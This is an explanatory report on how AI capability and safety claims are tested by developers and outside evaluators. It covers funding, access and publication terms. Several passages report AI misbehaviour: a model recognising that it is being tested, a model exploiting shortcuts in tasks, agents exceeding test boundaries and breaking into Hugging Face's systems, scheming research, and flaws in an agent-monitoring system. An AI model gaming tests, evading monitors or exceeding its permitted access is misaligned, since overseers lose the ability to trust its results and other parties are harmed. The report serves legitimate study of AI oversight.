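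Faults in a benchmark's marking can also inflate both developers' and outside scores, since an outsider who repeated the test faithfully would get the same inflated result. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) examined five cases in which a flaw let models earn marks they didn't deserve. The flaws added between 0.447 and 1.00 to scores on a scale from 0 to 1. In the worst case, on the benchmark WildClawBench, an empty submission could earn the marks. In the mildest, models found and used the research paper behind a question.

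A developer can also publish only accurate scores and still choose which ones to show. Asterisk's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* describes a mild example from the launch of GPT-4o. OpenAI showed the model's 88.7% on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, beside the scores of other models. GPT-4o had reasoned step by step before answering, and the others had not. Tested the same way as the others, it scored 87.2%. OpenAI disclosed the difference in a caption.

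The choice of benchmarks can matter more. According to the blog Live in the Future, DeepSeek used benchmarks it had selected itself and put its V4 model about two months behind the leading American models. NIST, which unlike DeepSeek had fixed its set of tests before seeing the results, put the model eight months behind. The blog calls the difference inflation, but both estimates could be based on accurate scores, because DeepSeek and NIST measured different things.

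*The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper by Singh, Nan and colleagues, found that Chatbot Arena let some developers test many private variants of a model and make public only the ones they liked. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. If all 27 had been equally good, the best score among them would on average have been about two standard errors too high. The site's operators replied that any developer could submit as many variants as it wished, and that it made no sense to publish scores for models the public could not use. This answers the complaint that the site favoured some developers by design, but a reader who sees only the winning score still can't tell how many other variants were tested.

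Developers seldom publish outright false scores, and their scores are often a reasonable guide to what a model can do with its developer's software and settings. But when two rival models differ by only a few points, these scores don't reliably show which one is better.

### Scores that are too low

Most of these errors make the model look more capable than it is. But on tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, a developer may prefer a low score, because it supports the case for releasing the model without extra safeguards. The developer can get a low score without cheating, by putting little effort into elicitation.

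*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) gives several examples. In one, Anthropic tested two of its models on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and reported 0.21 for Claude 3.6 Sonnet and 0.24 for its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, had already got 0.51 from the older model on the same tasks. That is 0.30 above Anthropic's score for the same model, ten times the difference Anthropic found between the two models. Anthropic had warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, but Stein-Perlman objects that it did not explain why.

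In another case, Meta concluded from its own tests that one of its models posed no serious hacking risk. Other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation, and the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman accepts that the model was not dangerous, but argues that Meta's tests could not have shown whether it was.

Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research skills and later recalculated it as about 0.72 by allowing the model several attempts. A single attempt is a bad measure of danger because someone who wants to do harm can try ten times and use the attempt that works.

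Stein-Perlman's larger criticism is that even the published results often fail to support the companies' conclusions about safety. OpenAI said in 2025 that its models were close to being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats, but not yet able to. Yet o3 had matched or beaten human experts on three of the four biology tests OpenAI reported, and nearly reached the ceiling on the fourth. OpenAI didn't say what result would have changed its conclusion. DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro gave scores on six multiple-choice tests without comparing them with human performance. Anthropic published thresholds for many of its tests but mostly didn't explain what they meant.

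The companies have a partial defence. A high score on biology questions doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, because answering them is very different from helping a novice through months of laboratory work. Publishing full details of the tests might also help people who intend harm. And companies don't always resolve doubts in their own favour. Anthropic, for example, said that its Claude Opus 4 model might have dangerous capabilities. Stein-Perlman also calls his examples of weak elicitation cherry-picked, and says that a systematic analysis is impossible because the companies publish too little. But none of this explains why a company could not state in advance which score would worry it, which Stein-Perlman thinks should be easy.

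One reader who replied to him doubted that companies would ever volunteer this information, but pointed out that outsiders can test public models themselves, which limits how inaccurate a report can be. The researchers who repeated Meta's tests did this, but outsiders can't test a model before its release without an invitation.

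## The organisations that test AI from outside

Developers invite few organisations to test a model before its release, partly because few could make good use of the access. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that non-profits and government institutes together employ only a few hundred people full time to evaluate the safety of the most advanced systems. METR has 21 to 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which mainly tests whether models deceive people, has 15 to 20. Companies and universities also employ evaluators, but many of them work only with products that anyone can buy.

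### Government institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the government's science and technology department. It says it has £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff. They study, among other things, how much AI systems can help with cyberattacks, what the systems can do without supervision and how they might sway people's opinions. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

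The institute doesn't need developers' money for its tests, but it can't make a developer hand over a model. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* describes its agreements with developers as voluntary. In April 2026 the institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos model, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). In September Anthropic let nobody outside the United States test Mythos 5.1. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* also cites a Politico report that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep other new models from the British until American officials had tested them. By October the institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

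Some of the companies the institute tests also give money to its grant fund, the Alignment Project, which pays outside researchers to work on making AI systems behave as intended. OpenAI has contributed £5.6 million of the fund's roughly £27 million, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* lists Anthropic among the other backers. OpenAI couldn't stop a test by withdrawing its money, but the institute would lose about a fifth of the funding for one of its main programmes.

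The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has much less money but, on paper, very good access. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that CAISI has had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since August 2024 and has since renegotiated them. It added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Under the newer agreements, developers may supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. This lets testers see what a model can do when it doesn't refuse requests.

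The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation was recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, from November 2026, gives its budget as $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told AP that the administration had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the industry, while others think that being closer to the president might bring the centre more money.

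A government evaluator can be independent of every developer and still report to someone with a stake in the results. The five questions about who writes, runs, pays for, gives access to and publishes a test miss this because they cover only the developer's involvement.

Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have formed similar institutes, according to The Star. *Frontier AI Auditing* does not list China or India among the members of the international network of these institutes. Governments seldom publish much about the tests they run, and the paper singles out the British institute for sharing a relatively large amount.

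### Non-profits and universities

In December 2025 eight groups founded the AI Evaluator Forum to agree on common standards. The founders include METR; SecureBio, which assesses biological risks; and Transluce, which specialises in examining the inner workings of models. All eight are in the United States or Britain. Such evaluators generally get their funding from both philanthropy and payments from AI companies.

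Epoch AI is the easiest to examine because it lists its donors. Its *Funders* page shows about $47.8 million from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving since 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026. The $47.8 million is about 96% of the donations for which the page gives an amount. Epoch has also done paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, and it invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks. It writes some tests itself, runs others that outsiders wrote, and collects results from elsewhere. It is one of the few evaluators that post a model's full answers and the mark each one received, which lets readers check the marking. It does this for most of the tests it runs.

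ARC Prize, which tested GPT-6 Astra on unfamiliar games, writes its own puzzles and runs models on them. Stanford's HELM project gives many models the same tests under the same conditions. Princeton's HAL, a founder of the Evaluator Forum, focuses on agents. EvalEval, a coalition of researchers, mostly studies the evaluations themselves.

### Companies

Vals AI tests models on the work of lawyers, bankers, engineers and doctors. It keeps the questions for its own benchmarks private, except for a published sample, and also runs public benchmarks such as SWE-bench. Artificial Analysis, its closest competitor, has expanded into testing models on legal and office work.

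Arena, the voting site formerly called Chatbot Arena, also sells private evaluations, according to Sacra's *Vals AI Benchmark Fragmentation Risk*. The security company Irregular tests models for developers, and others, such as Gray Swan and Haize Labs, try to break models' safeguards.

Scale AI sells training data to AI companies and also writes benchmarks. Meta, itself an AI developer, bought a 49% stake in it in 2025. In October 2026 Scale published DualChem, a test meant to help government agencies judge the risks of AI in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as the first benchmark from Scale's partnership with the American centre, which by then had stopped publishing its own research.

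The table shows how some of these organisations work. It groups four specialist non-profits because they are broadly similar, though their funding differs.

| Organisation | What it tests | Writes or runs tests | Who funds it | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Cyberattack, autonomy, influence on people, safeguards | Both | British government | Before release, by voluntary agreement |
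| CAISSI (US) | Capabilities that bear on national security | Both, partly through partners | US government | Before and after release, by agreement |
| METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Transluce | Autonomous work, deception, biological risk, models' inner workings | Both | Philanthropy and, for some, developers | Mostly as the public has it, with some deeper access by agreement |
| Epoch AI | Mathematics, science, software | Both | Mostly one grant-maker, with paid work for developers | Mostly as the public has it |
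| Vals AI | Law, finance, software, medicine | Both | Investors and customers | Mostly as customers have it |
| Arena | Which answers people prefer | Runs votes on visitors' own questions | Investors and sales of private evaluations | Developers submit models, including unreleased ones |

### Who owns FrontierMath

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. It announced that o3 had scored over 25% on the set, and Epoch AI later measured about 10%. Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms. OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems. It has 250 of them with solutions and was to receive the other 50 without solutions. Epoch may test any company's model on the set and publish the result, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

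Epoch also needed OpenAI's permission to reveal who had paid for the benchmark. It announced the benchmark in November 2024 without naming OpenAI, and got permission only shortly before OpenAI announced o3 that December. More than 60 mathematicians had contributed, and The Decoder reports that Epoch had not systematically told them of OpenAI's role. Epoch later admitted this was a mistake in a reply quoted in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*.

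Outsiders wrote the problems, but OpenAI paid for them, controlled access to o3, ran the test behind the 25% figure and decided when to announce it. The 50 reserved problems could not yet serve as a check because Epoch was still finishing them a month after the announcement.

OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems. Even if it kept that agreement, it could use the 250 problems and solutions it held to compare training methods and keep whichever raised the score. Its competitors could not, because they had never seen the questions. The 50 reserved problems are only a partial safeguard, because a small advantage would be hard to detect. Suppose a model's true score is 25% on both parts of the set. The standard error is about 6.1 points on the 50 reserved problems and 2.7 on the other 250, so the difference between the two has a standard error of about 6.7. The gap would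 have to reach roughly 13 points before anyone could be confident that familiarity with the 250 had helped.

OpenAI later commissioned a harder tier of 50 problems, and Epoch AI's *Epoch Impact Report 2025* says that 20 of them are a private holdout. That is a larger share than before but a smaller sample, so the holdout is no better at detecting a modest advantage. In 2026 OpenAI paid Epoch to audit FrontierMath's data, and Google DeepMind paid Epoch to evaluate a mathematical assistant on the benchmark. OpenAI, DeepMind's main rival, owns most of the benchmark's problems.

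### Vals AI and its investors

On 13 August 2026 Vals AI raised $40 million at a valuation of $400 million. Krishnan (2026), a co-founder of Vals, confirms the figures in *Series A* and names the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) as lead investor. According to a16z's *The Power Brokers*, the firm also has stakes in the developers OpenAI, xAI and Safe Superintelligence. Vals publishes scores for models from OpenAI and xAI, and those scores influence which models businesses buy.

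Vals's investors present it as a neutral party. *Investing in Vals* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares it with the credit-rating agencies Moody's and S&P, arguing that markets need an "independent scorekeeper" when sellers know more than buyers. The comparison is less reassuring than the investors intend, because companies that issue bonds pay the agencies to rate them, and before the 2008 financial crisis both agencies gave top ratings to mortgage securities that later failed.

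An investor in Vals is unlikely to ask for a better score for OpenAI, because the investment would lose most of its value if customers stopped believing the scores. If the $400 million valuation includes the new money, the whole round bought a tenth of the company. Other testers can also rerun the public benchmarks to check for bias. Keeping the other benchmarks private helps prevent contamination, but it also stops outsiders from rerunning them.

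Customers may matter more than investors. Vals sells to AI developers as well as to businesses that use AI, according to *Vals AI*, an investor research report by Sacra. Vals itself says it licenses private practice questions to companies, with statistical evidence that results on them track results on the real test. A developer could license these questions, use them to improve its model, and then have Vals score it. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes a similar arrangement at Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron. Enron paid Andersen about $27 million for consulting and $25 million for auditing, so Andersen was checking work it had helped design.

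For models already on sale, Vals does well on the five questions. It writes the private tests, runs them, needs no permission to access the models and decides what appears on its website. Krishnan writes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI have all cited its results in their model cards, though each company chooses which results to cite. The remaining question is who pays. Vals has announced that its revenue is eight times what it was in all of 2025, but has not given the amount or the share that comes from developers.

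### Competitors as testers

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own in-house tests on models the other had already released, and both published their findings that August. The tests covered safety and behaviour, such as whether models flatter users, but two companies could check each other's capability claims in the same way.

A rival AI developer has the staff, computing power and experience with elicitation that a non-profit of 20 people lacks, and it doesn't need the other company's money. When developers test each other's models, the result is a third-party evaluation, because the tester writes, runs and pays for the tests and decides what to publish, while the model's developer controls only access.

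An AI company that tests a competitor's models would gain from an unflattering result. But when the competitor is about to publish its own tests of the first company's models, both may be inclined to be polite, and neither wants to alarm regulators about AI in general. An outsider can't tell which of these motives had more influence. The evidence is most convincing when it goes against the tester's interest. If Anthropic repeated a mathematics test and got the same score that OpenAI had announced for its own model, that would be better confirmation than the same result from a firm OpenAI had hired. A much lower score would need checking by a third tester.

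### Crowded fields and empty ones

Evaluators with privileged access mostly test for biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber dangers, and for deception. Governments and the philanthropists who fund the non-profits care about these subjects. Evaluation companies concentrate on software, finance and law, where customers will pay for comparisons. Software attracts the most evaluators. Epoch and Vals both run SWE-bench Verified, METR has paid Epoch to build another software benchmark, and Vals sells a tool that turns a customer's code into a test.

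There is much less independent testing outside these fields. None of these organisations exists mainly to test teaching, translation or customer service, although companies sell AI for all three. Vals has some education tests, and worked with the civic groups Code for America and the Center for Civic Futures on a benchmark of questions about American food assistance, but these are sidelines. Epoch wrote a report with EPRI, an electricity research body, on the energy demand of AI training, which is different from checking a developer's claim about how much energy one of its models uses. Chinese developers' models get little outside testing before release. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports no known third-party test of a Chinese system before its launch, though anyone can test the many Chinese models that are free to download.

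A bank choosing between models will pay for a finance test. But a school has little to spend, and the benefits of a good teaching test would go to thousands of schools that did not pay for it.

### The argument over paid evaluators

Hard tests need funding, and Epoch AI approached several funders for FrontierMath before settling on OpenAI, which also supplied technical expertise. Without that money, FrontierMath might have been much smaller or not existed at all, and OpenAI's 25% claim would have rested on a test it had made itself. Defenders of such arrangements also say that funding need not affect results if the evaluator keeps the right to publish them. Epoch's policy is to ask for full editorial independence over anything publishable and to disclose industry sponsorship.

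There is some evidence for this defence. OpenAI sponsored Epoch and owned the test problems, but Epoch still published a score for the public version of o3 far below the one OpenAI had advertised. According to Sacra, Vals sells to developers, yet its SWE-bench scores are generally a few points lower than the ones the developers report.

But a right to publish results doesn't give an evaluator full control over which tests it builds. The funder has a large say, and an evaluator that wants another contract has reason to choose subjects the funder likes. OpenAI paid for a test of research-level mathematics, a field in which its models were improving fast, and no developer on Epoch's list paid for a study of how often its product gives customers wrong answers. The right to publish scores also didn't include the right to name the funder, so readers couldn't allow for OpenAI's interest during the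 first weeks after FrontierMath's release.

Evaluators who depend on AI developers for access to models face pressure even when the developers don't pay them. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that evaluators may avoid findings that could lead a developer to deny them access to its next model. Its authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Epoch, who would benefit from the larger auditing industry that the paper recommends. However, they have little reason to invent pressure on their own employers.

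If Epoch stopped taking developers' money, it would depend even more on the one grant-maker that already provides nearly all its listed donations. That grant-maker could shape Epoch's priorities, as OpenAI could. A more modest remedy is to publish what each developer pays. Epoch's page gives amounts for almost every large donation but none for its work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, so readers can't work out how much income it would lose if one of them stopped being a client.

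## What outside evaluators may see, test and publish

Outside testing may be rare partly because developers don't give outsiders enough access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: how deeply an evaluator can probe the model, what the developer reveals about it, and how long the evaluator has. Having a lot of one doesn't make up for a lack of another. For example, an evaluator may learn less from three days with a model's inner workings than from a month with the public version.

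### From a customer's account to an employee's desk

An ordinary customer account is enough to repeat many of the scores that developers advertise. It is also the right level of access for testing claims about a product on sale, because the evaluator meets the same safeguards as any buyer. An account is less useful for finding the most that a model can do. Safeguards can hide abilities, and Charnock and colleagues note that usage caps may stop testers from collecting enough answers. Distinguishing a model that gets 80% of questions right from one that gets 83% takes roughly 1,300 questions per model, the number at which the gap reaches two standard errors. Outsiders also can't repeat a test after the developer updates or retires the model. Some vendors, including sellers of legal software, don't let academics buy the product at all.

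Early access to a finished model lets evaluators check a claim before buyers rely on it, but they seldom get much time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They write that in one to three weeks, testers can run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but usually can't design new tests or rerun those that failed. A fault in the testers' own harness may then be mistaken for a limit of the model. If the period is longer, however, the developer may change the model in the meantime and release a version that nobody outside has tested.

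Evaluators learn more if the developer also hands over reasoning traces, the records of a model's intermediate reasoning. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 reason to think that a high score might block its release. The model still answered correctly, so it didn't seem to be hiding its abilities. But its traces, unlike its scores, suggested that it had often recognised a test of whether it behaves as intended. Moderate or stronger signs of this appeared in 52% of the samples, compared with 0% of the control samples.

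Reading what a model did during a test can also change a capability estimate. METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete with a given reliability, based on how long they take a human. GPT-5.4 at first seemed to manage tasks of about 13 hours, but human reviewers found that some of its successes came from exploiting shortcuts in the tests. Without those successes, the estimate was about 6 hours.

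Developers can also share log-probabilities, which record the chance a model assigns to each possible next word. If a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly one time in three, a tester with ordinary access would have to ask it about 90 times to estimate that rate with a standard error of five percentage points. A tester with log-probabilities can read the rate from a single query if the model answers without reasoning first.

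Refusals complicate tests of dangerous abilities, because a model that declines to explain how to culture a virus scores zero, just like a model that doesn't know how. Some developers therefore lend evaluators a helpful-only version, which answers even harmful requests. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), a panel of experts used this kind of model to work through biological scenarios they had devised and rated how useful its guidance was. The results of such tests suggest what a model could do if its safeguards failed. They don't show how the public product behaves, as OpenAI (2026) cautions about outside cyber tests of its models. A helpful-only version adds little when testing claims about ordinary tasks like accounting, because models rarely refuse to do them.

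Apollo Research argues that tests of the final model won't be enough to detect scheming, in which a model pursues its own aims while seeming to cooperate. It proposes that outsiders also examine training checkpoints (copies of the model saved at different points in its training), training tasks, the rewards the model received and the developer's response to warning signs. With these, an evaluator can see when a behaviour appeared and what training came before it. An early checkpoint is little help in predicting how well the released product will perform, since later training changes the model.

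Access to training data could help evaluators check ordinary capability claims. Charnock and colleagues include controlled searches of the data among the fullest forms of disclosure. An evaluator who searched for 200 test questions and found 60 of them would have strong evidence that the test was contaminated. Finding none would be weaker evidence that the test was clean, because the data could still contain paraphrases or translations of the questions.

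An evaluator with access like an employee's can read internal documents, use internal systems and talk to staff. Such an evaluator could count how many times a developer ran a benchmark before announcing its best result, which nobody can do from outside, though this access would not fix a flawed benchmark. Without it, an evaluator may have to rely on the developer's statements. For example, OpenAI once told METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results.

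Charnock and colleagues suggest that for a minor update, it may be enough for evaluators to ask the model questions, with little background information. They reserve full access mainly for models with far greater abilities than earlier ones and for releases that depend on the evaluation's result.

### Three arrangements in 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to place outside evaluators inside the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI also promised "employee-like access". OpenAI had already run a small pilot that summer. The table compares the pilot with the two main arrangements that followed.

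| | METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic | Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 21 July to 11 August | Announced 15 October | Agreed 16 November |
| Staff | One from each group | Six | Six from Apollo, no figures reported for the others |
| Duration | Three weeks | No end date reported | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce |
| Limits | Escorts on site, OpenAI's devices only, some technical staff | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | No internal chat, and mostly staff whom OpenAI has approved |
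| Publication | A broad summary, with redactions that evaluators couldn't disclose | METR's own findings, with narrow redactions that it can dispute in public | Varies by group |

In the pilot, METR and Redwood, another safety non-profit, examined the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. They found flaws, which OpenAI says it has since fixed. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page account, while the public received only a general account. UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system* adds that the pilot was meant to test deep access, and that the evaluators did not intend it to make the monitoring system fully transparent. That is a fair aim for a first attempt, but it leaves readers with little information to assess.

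Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and access roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to the broadcaster CNA. Anthropic can't veto their findings. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on similar risks. The company compares the researchers to the inspectors whom regulators station in large banks. The comparison is generous to Anthropic, because METR is there by invitation, whereas a bank can't choose its inspectors or send them home.

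METR is the only evaluator in the top tier of Anthropic's three-tier system. Evaluators in the middle tier will get less information than METR but can also publish without approval. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio is in that tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the review. Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, is also working with Anthropic on evaluations.

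OpenAI's four agreements cover different questions. Apollo will investigate whether training rewarded models for working covertly against their developers, whether tests or internal use have revealed such behaviour, and whether OpenAI would detect the reasoning behind it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, training in which a model earns rewards for successful attempts. Transluce will assess how good OpenAI's own behavioural tests are, and plans a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers make improvements.

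The newsletter thezvi, which quotes the terms at length, welcomes the work but says Goodfire's part looks much like contract work for OpenAI, and complains that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Apollo's publication terms are fairly strong by comparison. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential details but can't demand removal just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. But Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The confirmation requirement prevents an engineer's mistaken remark from being published as fact, but it also lets OpenAI delay or weaken an awkward finding.

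Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors has access to OpenAI's internal Slack. Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with employees who approach the team and whom OpenAI hasn't approved, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

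Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI in many cases approves each member of an assessor's team, and that access varies widely between groups. The approval is more worrying, because a company that can reject individual evaluators can keep out the ones it finds difficult, while some variation is to be expected because different tests need different access. OpenAI concedes in its announcement that METR's assessment is narrower than the one METR proposed in October. Whatever the merits of each limit, the result is well short of what Altman promised.

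These projects also use up scarce people. Unless Apollo hires, its team of six will take up 30–40% of its staff for four months.

### Why developers set limits

Developers worry that evaluators could leak trade secrets, and the worry has some technical basis. Charnock and colleagues note that a tester can use log-probabilities to infer a model's size and parts of its design. With deeper access, a tester may be able to recover some of the model's parameters, the numbers learned in training that make up the model.

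Misuse is another concern. Someone with a helpful-only model could use it to plan a cyberattack, and a detailed record of how testers got round a safeguard could help others do the same. Accidents also happen during testing. In August 2026 OpenAI reported that two outside testing partners had identified incidents in which its models went beyond the intended boundaries of a test.

Evaluators who work with several developers could also unintentionally pass knowledge between rivals. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report, describes two measures under discussion: having a developer's employees watch evaluators work, and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. The second would be expensive in a field this small. METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI and would need a separate team for each.

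The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, recommends giving assessors "only the minimum information necessary". Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably give more and still manage the risks. Testers can query a model in depth while its parameters stay on the developer's servers, and they can work on site, with temporary accounts and under confidentiality agreements. Other industries already admit inspectors on such terms. Charnock and colleagues accept that these precautions take up staff time and that some privacy tools are not yet efficient enough for very large models.

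The reasons justify some limits much better than others. A trade secret can justify blacking out a paragraph about a model's design. It hardly justifies forbidding evaluators to say that they blacked anything out, as in the summer pilot, because that fact reveals no secret. Secrecy is also a weak reason to restrict which employees evaluators may meet when the evaluators have signed confidentiality agreements.

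### Who controls the report

OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside testers in November 2025. Testers needed OpenAI's written approval to publish anything, and anything they discovered using an unreleased model counted as OpenAI's confidential information. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy. Tests on these terms are second-party evaluations. OpenAI offers all its testers payment that doesn't depend on their results, and some decline it. METR takes no payment for its evaluations but accepts access and free use of the models.

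In AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (18 September 2026), more than 100 researchers and heads of testing organisations set out five conditions they would require.

1. Evaluators have full editorial control. No developer owns or governs them, they have no other significant business with the developer, and their pay doesn't depend on their findings.

2. Each developer embeds several organisations with different expertise and lets them publish their disagreements.

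3. Evaluators can disclose their methods, findings and terms of access. Developers can redact for a limited time, and only to protect critical interests such as security and intellectual property. Evaluators can also speak directly to the developer's board.

4. Evaluators have protection from lawsuits and loss of funding if they reach unflattering conclusions.

5. Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who assess comparable risks, including private conversations with staff. The exceptions are for the data of customers and other outsiders.

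METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes closest to meeting the access condition, though it also does not cover model architecture. OpenAI does better on the number of organisations, since Anthropic has only one evaluator in its top tier. The first condition could be awkward for some signatories. Rayan Krishnan of Vals AI signed in a personal capacity, but his company sells to AI developers and would be excluded if those sales count as significant business.

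Anthropic and OpenAI both accepted the principle of editorial independence in September. Reuters, citing unnamed people familiar with the talks, reported that as late as 5 October both were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic had softened its position in some talks by 8 October, and a week later it announced that it would not veto METR's findings. Anthropic told Reuters that the account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that it kept a right of approval only for firms it was working with for the first time. OpenAI said that it did not want approval over the full text of reports, and that evaluators can normally disclose whether it made major redactions. The summer pilot was an exception.

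A developer can influence a report even if it cannot veto it. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know they give something up for their privileged access. Her view is supported by METR and Redwood's inquiry into a July incident in which OpenAI's agents, during a test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood stood by their findings and said that, apart from redactions of non-public information, nothing important to their conclusions had been removed. But they also said that their worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

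METR has also publicly criticised a company that gave it access. In May 2026 it reviewed a section of an Anthropic risk report about AI systems that automate research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Five months later Anthropic gave METR more access than it gave any other evaluator. This shows that an evaluator can criticise a developer and still be given access later, though one case can't show that criticism never harms an evaluator.

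### Access is not evidence

METR's review of Anthropic illustrates the point in the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists what the reviewers saw that the public did not: five passages missing from the public version of the report, a draft of an internal review, and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. METR then judged that a survey about the use of Anthropic's models, part of the company's case, provided little evidence about the level of risk. Its reasons included the sample size and the way the survey framed its questions, which more access would not have changed.

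Evaluators can be hampered by too much material as well as too little. METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI on the Hugging Face inquiry but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. There was so much to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

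Even with the best access, evaluators must decide how much effort to put into a test. When Britain's AI Security Institute raised the budget in a cyberattack test from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the top budget. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have underestimated the model, even after reading internal documents. OpenAI's playbook recommends that reports describe such a score as a lower bound and state the harness, the budget, and any checks for leaked questions and refusals.

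OpenAI asks evaluators to run its models in Codex, its own coding agent, at least as a baseline. The request is reasonable because scores depend heavily on the harness, but it gives OpenAI some influence over the test. Evaluators can limit that influence by also publishing results from a second harness.

### Claims about ordinary work

All three of these arrangements are about risk, and nobody in them has the job of checking whether a model does the everyday work that its developer advertises. The Frontier Model Forum's report on third-party assessment excludes "general model performance evaluations" from its scope. OpenAI invites independent testing in areas that include biological and cyber threats, AI systems that improve themselves, and scheming. METR's staff at Anthropic assess the company's risks, incidents and practices.

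Suppose a developer claims that its model can prepare a company's accounts to a professional standard, or translate contracts from Polish into Portuguese. To check either claim, an evaluator needs accounts or contracts that the model hasn't seen, professionals to mark the results, and customer access to the model. The evaluator might learn from training records whether questions had leaked, and from the developer's internal logs how many attempts lay behind an advertised score, but could run the test without either.

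Lack of access explains why outsiders do so little testing of unreleased models and dangerous abilities, but it does much less to explain why nobody has repeated thousands of ordinary scores. Most of the releases that Baack and colleagues studied were models that anyone could download and inspect internally, yet outsiders don't check most developers' scores.

The AI Evaluator Forum's letter acknowledges that embedding a few organisations is not enough, and also calls on developers to widen access for independent researchers. Someone checking the accounting claim would benefit more from higher usage limits and continued access to older versions of a model than from being embedded with the developer.

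## Who pays for outside tests and who must accept them

If restricted access isn't the main reason why outsiders repeat so few of the tests behind developers' advertised scores, perhaps nobody has enough to gain from repeating them. The argument for this explanation has five premises.

1. A published test result helps everyone who reads it, so no single reader has much reason to pay for the test.
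2. Tests of new models are expensive and getting more so.
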